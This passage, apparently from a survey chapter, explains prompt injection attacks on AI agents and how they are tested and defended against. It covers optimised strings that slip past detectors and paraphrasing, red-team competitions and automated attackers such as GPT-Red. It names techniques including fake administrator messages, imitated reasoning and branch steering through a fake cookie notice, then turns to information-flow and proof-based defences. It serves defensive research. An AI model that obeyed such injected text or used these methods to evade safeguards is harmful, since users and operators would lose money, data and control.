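where L₁ is lower when the agent is more likely to obey, L₂ is lower when the detector is more likely to approve the text, and α sets the balance. One detector had flagged 61 percent of the original attacks. After optimisation, it flagged 1 percent for one agent and 10 percent for the other.

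The researchers also adapted the method for other defences. Optimised strings often look like gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text can catch them. To get past this filter, the researchers used a version of the method that produces more natural wording. Another defence paraphrases outside text to break up such strings, so they optimised the text so that the attack would survive paraphrasing.

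The results don't show how much each defence helps, because Zhan and colleagues compared optimised attacks on defended agents with plain attacks on undefended ones. The plain attacks succeeded 56 percent of the time against one agent and 9 percent against the other, and optimised strings might have raised those rates too. The agents also ran on models that were small even in 2025, and few outsiders have white-box access to a company's agent.

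### Learning from failed attempts

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a static test allows, so some of the difference in results could come from repetition alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separated the effect of repetition from that of adaptation.

The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as getting a model to reveal a password or approve a bad supplier. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, in 945 contests total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time.

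| Defending model | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures in the conference abstract, 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

To test the effect of learning, the team ran three scenarios with and without the attacker's memory of earlier rounds. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with memory and none without it, despite having 15 tries in both cases. Feedback therefore made a large difference in these scenarios, beyond the benefit of repeated tries.

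The team also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. They worked again 67 percent of the time on the original model but only 12 percent of the time on the other two models. A static test often resembles the replays on other models, since its attacks were developed against earlier systems. A new model may resist most of them and still have weaknesses of its own.

The benchmark may overstate how much later rounds matter, because its designers revised scenarios partly so that attacks could emerge over several rounds. It also ran each pair of models only five times per scenario, and the defenders produced text without using real tools. In a separate test, attack success fell from 57 to 31 percent when the defender remembered the conversation. The benchmark's results therefore apply better to an attacker who can keep opening new sessions than to one limited to a single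 conversation.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues had resources that few criminals could match, but they say they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not what resources it takes to break them. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's computing on ordinary hardware doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does.

Their data also suggest that many attacks didn't need the full budget. With Gemini, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. The supplier in the accounts assistant's threat model can send 100 emails a month. But they would see only whether the money arrived, while the search attack received much more detailed feedback after every query.

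A real attacker could rehearse on a substitute system instead, but Jain and colleagues' replay results suggest that most of this effort would be wasted if the substitute used a different model from the target's.

The attackers' access to confidence scores is a fair objection to the results for filters, but not to those for Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, which have no filter. People in the competition didn't know whether a defence was present, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where the team compared people with the automated search, which succeeded in 69 percent of them. A test can also report results separately for each level of attacker access. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, includes attackers who don't know the defence, attackers who refine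 their web pages using its responses, and attackers who reuse pages optimised against another agent.

The 12 defences can't all be ranked against each other, because the tests measured different things. Success against StruQ meant making the model print a chosen phrase, while success in AgentDojo meant causing an unauthorised action. Nasr and colleagues say they did not intend a ranking. They only needed to compare each defence with its own earlier result to conclude that the original tests were misleading.

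A defence can also be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. The team agrees that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and scans of the public web have found mostly simple injections. But how much harder varies widely. With Gemini, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 13 to 14, too small an increase to deter many attackers. PIGuard raised it to 46 and stopped 29 percent of the attacks, but nearly halved the agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

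Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, so the paper goes too far in concluding that prompting defences add no robustness. The team expects a larger budget to overcome this, which is plausible but untested.

Static tests are still useful as a first check because they take little effort to run. An adaptive attacker can use every attack on the fixed list and invent others, so a high attack success rate on the list is strong evidence of a problem, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of robustness.

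### Defences that held in 2026

Some newer defences have survived adaptive tests, though usually narrow ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first retested seven defences from the same four families. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7 percent under fixed attacks to 41.8 percent under adaptive ones. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the team had selected as vulnerable.

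He and colleagues argue that the older defences fail because they judge whether outside text looks like an attack, and an attacker can always reword an attack. Their defence, RETA, trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, which an outsider can't change. The accounts assistant would have to explain why a payment follows from the company's instructions.

RETA's training uses attacks generated by another model. In an earlier experiment, that model kept producing variations of two successful templates. Training on these made the defended model more vulnerable to an unfamiliar type of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. The team therefore rewarded the attacking model for finding different strategies.

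Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against RETA, averaging 2.92 percent on one small model and 3.75 percent on another. If each attack covered 40 cases, as in the earlier tests, those averages represent 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials per model. This is a good result, but RETA's developers ran the attacks, and most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests run by their own developers.

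Other defences put the rules outside the model, where persuasive text can't change them directly. Progent checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of permissions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. Their adaptive attack had a lower success rate against Progent, 2.6 percent.

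That attack was a single handwritten template aimed at the language model that updates Progent's permissions. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that making the malicious action look harmless may also have made the agent less likely to perform it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools based on the same approach.

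Checks in ordinary code have also done well at protecting secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements against an attacker that kept revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits jobs where the developer knows exactly which secrets to look for, but it wouldn't detect a fraudulent payment. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that adaptive attackers could not authorise a forbidden action, which a proof had shown to be impossible, but they modestly weakened a separate defence that had no such proof.

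Models themselves have become much better at resisting known attacks. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a public competition worked less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) still found successful attacks by using a group of attacking agents that shared notes. They tested Gemini without its external protections and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as getting it to record a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor. Gemini therefore couldn't resist simply by recognising a dangerous action, which probably made these attacks easier than ones aimed at theft.

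Every model that Kurakin and colleagues tested became less resistant when the attackers used a more capable model. A system that scores well against today's attackers may therefore score worse against later ones, even if the system itself stays the same.

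## How are people and automated attackers used in testing?

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as security experts or members of an organisation who plan and carry out attacks on that organisation, sometimes while a "blue team" responds. Today the attackers may also be thousands of outside participants competing for prizes, or a language model trained to attack.

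### A red-team exercise from start to finish

Suppose the company hires four testers to attack the accounts assistant for two weeks. The two sides first agree that the testers may attack the filter, the records, the model and the payment tool, but not the bank or any real supplier. The testers work on a copy of the workflow with invented suppliers and no real money, because a successful attack on the live system would send out real money.

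The threat model determines what access the attackers get. For example, they might get a supplier's email account and a copy of the assistant's standing instructions, but no passwords. They also get specific goals, such as diverting a payment or obtaining a competitor's prices, because "make it misbehave" would be too vague to score.

The company and the testers should agree in writing on what counts as a successful attack before testing starts, or they will argue about each result afterwards. Payment records can show whether money went to the wrong account, but someone has to read the system's replies to find a leaked price. The testers also log failed attacks, because the success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed.

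Suppose 118 emails work, not counting exact copies. The testers group them by the weakness that each one exploits:

| Weakness | Working emails | Worst result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts a supplier's claim to have changed banks | 96 | One payment under $10,000 goes to a thief | High |
| The model obeys text that imitates the finance department | 15 | One payment under $10,000 goes to a thief | High |
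| The model answers requests for a price comparison | 6 | A supplier learns competitors' prices | Medium |
| The model saves a new account number in the supplier's record | 1 | Every later payment to that supplier goes to a thief | Critical |

Severity depends on how much harm an attack can do and how easily someone could repeat it. The number of attack emails that worked is a poor measure of severity because it mostly reflects which trick the testers tried most, and the worst weakness in this test appeared only once.

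The company then repairs the workflow. Restricting payments to accounts on file fixes the first two weaknesses but not the last, which lets an attacker change the account details on file. The company therefore also has to stop the model from editing bank details.

In the retest, the testers send all 118 emails again and then, knowing how the repairs work, look for ways around them. Ideally, some new testers join them. The company also runs genuine invoices through the workflow to check that it still pays them.

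### Who does the attacking

| Attackers | What they are good at finding | Main cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Combinations of flaws specific to one workflow | Days or weeks of skilled work | A few people have a limited range of ideas |
| Public competition | A wide range of attacks on many models | Prizes, judging and safe simulations | The organisers choose the scenarios in advance |
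| Bug bounty | Flaws in a live product, including ones nobody planned to test | A payment for each confirmed flaw, and staff to check reports | Nobody counts the failed attempts, so there is no success rate |
| Automated attacker | Many variations, tried again after every update | Computing, and a simulation that can score attacks | It may keep repeating whatever works |

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Because it pays only for results, a month without reports may mean that the product is secure or that nobody skilled was looking.

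Test results depend heavily on the attackers' skill. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest run by HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and Hack The Box, a security training company. About 98 percent of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34 percent solved the last one. Some may have run out of time or interest, but the tasks with several layers of defence stopped many players. A few experts may therefore still break a system that many casual attackers could not.

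### The 2025 competition and its successor

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, a medical clerk's assistant had to keep other patients' records private. Software judged the entries, and government experts decided appeals.

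The participants caused over 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation tested. Attacks planted in outside content succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent. The overall success rate was 12.7 percent, although 62,000 violations is only about 3.4 percent of the 1.8 million attempts. The two percentages apparently differ because the published rates count user sessions, and one session can include many attempts.

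The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. With one try per scenario, attacks succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, the success rate approached 100 percent for most models. Attacks that had succeeded against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

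A successor took place in late 2025, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for success. The agent had to take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

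These figures can't show whether agents became safer between the two competitions, because the scenarios, the rules and the way of counting all changed. The ranking of models is also approximate. Participants chose their own targets without knowing the models' names, and the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That could mean participants were still finding new weaknesses when the competition ended, or that they were reusing old attacks with new wording. The organisers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts, but changing one letter changes the fingerprint, so this method would not have removed reworded attacks.

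Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks transferred mostly from robust models to weaker ones. Of the attacks that worked on Alibaba's open model Qwen, 95 didn't work on any closed model. Testers who can collect only a few attacks should therefore collect them against the most robust model available.

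Competitions are cheap for the number of attacks they produce. Prizes came to $171,800 in the first, or less than $3 per successful attack, and $40,000 in the second, or less than $5. These figures leave out the cost of staff and computing, and many hours of participants' unpaid work.

### Automated attackers on AgentDojo

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared two automated attacks, GCG and TAP, on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. GCG is a white-box gradient attack that produces strings of odd-looking tokens. TAP is a black-box search in which an attacking model writes and revises injections and another scores them.

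TAP's best version succeeded 45.2 percent of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1 percent for GCG, and took less computing time. In a smaller experiment, choosing GCG's tokens at random worked about as well as using the gradient. So white-box access gave the attacker little advantage, at least with this method and amount of computing.

The strength of the attacking model mattered most when one injection had to work across many tasks:

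| Attacking model | One injection per task: Qwen3-4B | One injection per task: GPT-5 | One injection for many tasks: Qwen3-4B | One injection for many tasks: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Part of the difference may come from willingness rather than skill. Attacking models sometimes refused, and a few wrote injections that warned the target about the attack. Before the researchers changed the attackers' instructions, about 47 percent of GPT-5-mini's unsuccessful searches ended in an empty injection or a refusal. A company that tests its workflow with an ordinary commercial model as the attacker could mistake such refusals for robustness.

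GPT-5 was far more robust than Qwen3-4B, but comparing a leading model with a very small one doesn't show that closed models are generally safer than open ones. Crude claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like ordinary content, such as a bill with payment details. GPT-5 also often asked the user a question before acting, which stopped the attack. The accounts assistant would lose that protection if it ran with no one available to answer.

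Hofer and colleagues also took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The strings succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2 percent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment didn't include TAP's plain-language injections. Results from the competitions suggest that those transfer better, especially if someone develops them against a strong model.

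### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers to find and repair flaws in its browser agent. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues) presented a much larger effort, in which OpenAI trained a model specifically to attack other models. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

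The method is self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models improve by competing. One round works like this:

1. Software chooses a task, a defending model, a place where an outsider's text could appear and a harmful goal.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. Automated checks reject the final injection if it breaks the threat model, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker then gets no reward.
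4. If the injection is valid, the defender does the task with the injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the harmful goal is achieved. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task. Training adjusts both models accordingly.

As the defender learns to resist one attack, the attacker has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different strengths led it to search for each one's weaknesses.

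To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from the late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios, while people did so in 13 percent. The conditions weren't equal, because the competitors divided their efforts among 13 unnamed models, while GPT-Red concentrated on one target in OpenAI's own copy of the test and had a tool for trying out attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it lacked this tool and much better when it had it. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

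GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information suggesting that the message came from a trusted administrator. In ten simulated data thefts from a programming agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy cases, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

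One of GPT-Red's strongest attacks imitates the target's reasoning, so the target continues as if it had written the planted text. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, but people in the spring 2025 competition had already used fake reasoning in a similar way.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted 95.9 percent of fake-reasoning attacks, up from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. In the competition scenarios, less than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 84 percent, which was a share of scenarios rather than attempts. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities didn't decline.

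GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which a user types in to override the developer's instructions. It did worse on material that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training, including particularly strong attacks and the whole area of programming agents. It resisted more than half of the attacks in this material, and up to 89 percent in the best case.

GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A smaller controlled experiment supports the method more clearly. Defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

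OpenAI built the attacker (GPT-Red), trained the defender (GPT-5.6), and chose the tests and scoring rules. It also keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. The order of training favoured the defender, since GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A tougher test would use a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6, preferably by someone outside the company. GPT-Red had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages, so its failure to break a model in those ways is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

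### Thousands of successes, a few techniques

A red team's successes are often used as training data, and it seems natural that more of them would produce a safer agent. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested this in November 2026 with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of tasks. The team then retrained a copy of the model on each attacker's successes, using reinforcement learning, and tested both copies on 40 other pairs with three unfamiliar attacks:

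| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Task pairs broken | 33.4% | 68.8% |
| Successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Success of the strongest unfamiliar attack after retraining | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |

The larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack. Both agents were probably still safer than the original model. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team picked those 40 pairs because simple attacks already worked on them when Qwen3-4B was unprotected.

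PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of three other comparisons, which used a different model or training method. But the differences were only one or two task pairs out of 40 and could easily be due to chance, so the evidence against the larger collection comes mainly from one comparison.

The team attributes this to both attackers finding a few techniques that worked and reusing them. For example, an attacker might claim on task after task that the user's request is already complete, and then give the agent a new one. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their program could satisfy such a check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

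To measure variety in technique, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. Another model then rated how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's score stopped rising early in its run, even though both kept producing successful injections.

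The team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward for new techniques:

extra reward = s × (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is how fully the known techniques explain it. A successful attack with an E of 0.9 earns only 0.1, while one that uses a completely new technique earns 1. Its score on the separate collection reached about 0.6. When the researchers repeated the same retraining with PIPETTE-Red's attacks, the strongest unfamiliar attack succeeded on 20 percent of the 40 pairs.

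PIPETTE-Red also collected the most injections, 8,299, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Variety matters because a real attacker can choose any technique. If ten techniques work on the accounts assistant, training it on 7,000 examples of one may leave it vulnerable to the other nine. A hundred examples covering all ten could protect it better.

He and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that lack of variety caused the difference. The collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled tasks, and nobody has checked the model's ratings of techniques against human judgement.

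Other researchers have started to aim for variety in attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the range of techniques its attacker finds, and notes that most earlier prompt injection programs focused on success rates. For jailbreaks, the Rainbow Teaming method searches for a working attack for each combination of harm and attack style.

Human testers can also roughly estimate what they have missed. If n attacks succeeded, and f techniques appeared only once among them, then about f/n of the same testers' next successes should use a new technique. In the invented exercise, one of the four weaknesses appeared once among 118 working emails, so the estimate is just under 1 percent. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the missing techniques are or predict what different testers would find. It is also misleading for an automated attacker that repeats itself, because every repeat increases n and makes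 the search look more complete.

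## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

When a search for attacks fails, either the system is robust or the search was too weak. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated class can change a stated outcome, such as the label on a picture or the destination of a payment, so it removes this doubt for that class. Attacks outside the class may still work, so a certificate's usefulness depends on how well the class covers what a real attacker can do.

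### Certificates for classifiers

Formal verification tools can check every permitted version of an image at once. Exact methods turn the network and the perturbation budget into mathematical constraints and determine whether any permitted input changes the answer. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a safe image. In 2019, exact methods couldn't handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and conservative ones didn't work on networks large enough for ImageNet (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

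Randomized smoothing gets around this by never analysing the network. It turns any classifier f into a new, smoothed classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Run f on each noisy copy.
3. Output the label that f gives most often.

Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

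R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed number has a 90 percent chance of falling below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a little more than RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

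The proof works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most votes from such a shift. With two labels, even that f gives the original label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) after a change of length d. In the example, this probability falls to one half, a tied vote, when d reaches 0.64. The proof holds for any f, however large.

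Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the team estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies, which left at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture this way took 110 seconds. The number of copies limits the certified radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certificate can't extend beyond about 3.8σ.

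A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 noisy copies of the input and took 0.15 seconds. The smoothed classifier abstains if the vote among them is too close. An attacker can cause abstentions by changing the input so that the vote is nearly tied, which harms availability without producing a wrong label.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Robust accuracy, as testers measure it, counts the images on which their attacks failed. For the same classifier, images and budget,

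certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

An image without a certificate may still be robust, so a better proof can raise certified accuracy. Accuracy measured under attack can fall if the model is tested with a better attack.

On ImageNet, the 2019 classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise, so clean accuracy fell from 67 percent to 57 and then 44. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at 0.5 to 71 percent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

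These radii are small for such large pictures. An ImageNet picture at the usual size contains about 150,000 numbers, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over it moves each number by a third of one brightness level. RobustBench's ImageNet budget allows each number to change by up to four levels, and a certificate would need a radius of about 6 to cover it. Smoothing works on large networks, but the robustness it proves is much weaker than the robustness that attacks routinely test.

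It is also hard to apply to the accounts assistant's inbox, because Gaussian noise has no meaning for words.

### Restricting what a fooled model can do

Designers of agents usually assume that an attacker can fool the model. They try to prove that a fooled model can't do certain kinds of harm, rather than prove anything about the model itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it proposes agents that do narrower jobs.

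The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". It uses two models and a program that runs between them, which TechSpot describes in plain terms. Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice:

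1. A privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the amount due, looks up the supplier's account and makes the payment.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it send money.
3. The interpreter, which is the software running the program, labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the email's amount inherits the email's label.
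4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies set in advance. One policy might be that account numbers must come from the company's own records. If a call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee.

A cover letter claiming that the supplier has changed banks would fail here. The privileged model never reads it, and the program already specifies where to find the account number. The letter could still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount.

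*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties, and this example shows the difference between them. Control-flow integrity means that an attacker can't change which actions run, in what order or under what conditions. Data-flow security means that an attacker can't corrupt the values those actions use. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text guarantees only control-flow integrity, so the labels and policies have to protect the values.

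Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77 percent of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

### Information-flow control

Some jobs are hard to plan before reading anything. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the right actions depend on what the list contains. FIDES, a Microsoft system, therefore lets its planner choose one action at a time (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

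Information-flow control labels every piece of data and restricts where data with each label may go. FIDES uses one label for trustworthiness and another for confidentiality. Combined data get the stricter label, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted, and a summary of two documents may go only to people allowed to read both.

Once an ordinary agent reads an untrusted email, everything in its context becomes untrusted, and a sensible policy then forbids it to send messages or money. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs something from the email, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

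With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched the policy checks off, every planner they tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable to some attacks, so hiding the text wasn't enough. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1. These figures don't show whether FIDES is more useful than CaMeL, since the published comparisons use different models and baselines.

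Its successor, PRUDENTIA, takes extra steps to plan when to reveal a variable or ask for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) attributes the extra turns in both systems mainly to calls to the quarantined model and, for PRUDENTIA, to this planning.

FIDES tracks data as the agent copies it, but a decision can reveal a secret without copying any of it. Suppose an agent replies "yes" if the company's bank balance is above $1 million and "no" otherwise. The reply doesn't contain the balance, but the recipient still learns something about it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks, and presents a small programming language for agents that does track them. The language's own guarantee is probabilistic, because language model outputs are random, and it does not cover what an attacker can learn from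 whether a program finishes.

### Agents that use a screen

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieve without this restriction.

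An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch it takes, which the researchers call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Policies are little help because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but then designed attacks that exploited the weaknesses of each check.

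### A machine-checked proof

The most detailed proofs for agents so far are in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026). Dongol wrote them in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof, and used them to decide whether 25 small example agents were secure.

The first difficulty was defining security. Under a strict definition, noninterference, nothing an outsider receives may depend on private data. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free would violate this by doing its job. Dongol instead compares each agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor (the software that allows or denies tool calls) but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent would also tell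 them apart.

The central result is the fence theorem. If the monitor removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them, then no injection can add a leak, whatever text the model treats as an instruction. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the point at which the model follows an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies.

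Small design differences determine whether an agent passes. If it reads an attacker's email and then a secret before giving up its email tool, an injection can make it send the secret. Similarly, if a user approves "the next email", an injection can make the agent send a different one. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved reply.

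A fence also stops the agent from sending a legitimate reply after reading an email. This doesn't violate the definition, because the reference agent loses the same tool, and a monitor that denied every request would also satisfy the definition.

The definition can also allow a serious leak. Suppose an agent lets outsiders check whether a guess at a passcode is right. An injection that reveals the whole passcode still counts as relatively secure, because outsiders could have told any two passcodes apart with some guess. Dongol acknowledges this and notes that a stricter comparison would limit what the attacker learns from a single query.

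The proofs cover only leaks, so a fraudulent payment that reveals nothing is outside their scope. They also assume that showing the user a reply does nothing an attacker can see, such as loading an image. The EchoLeak attack got data out through an image that loaded when the reply was shown.

### What the guarantees leave out

A system can perfectly enforce a bad policy. If the accounts assistant's policy allows account numbers to come from emails, CaMeL will pay the thief without breaking any rule. Labels can also be wrong, because these systems usually treat whatever the user types as trusted. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system trusts it as if the user had written it.

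Permitted actions can also cause harm. For example, a poisoned document can lead to a misleading summary that a person then acts on. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded attacks that affect only the text a user reads.

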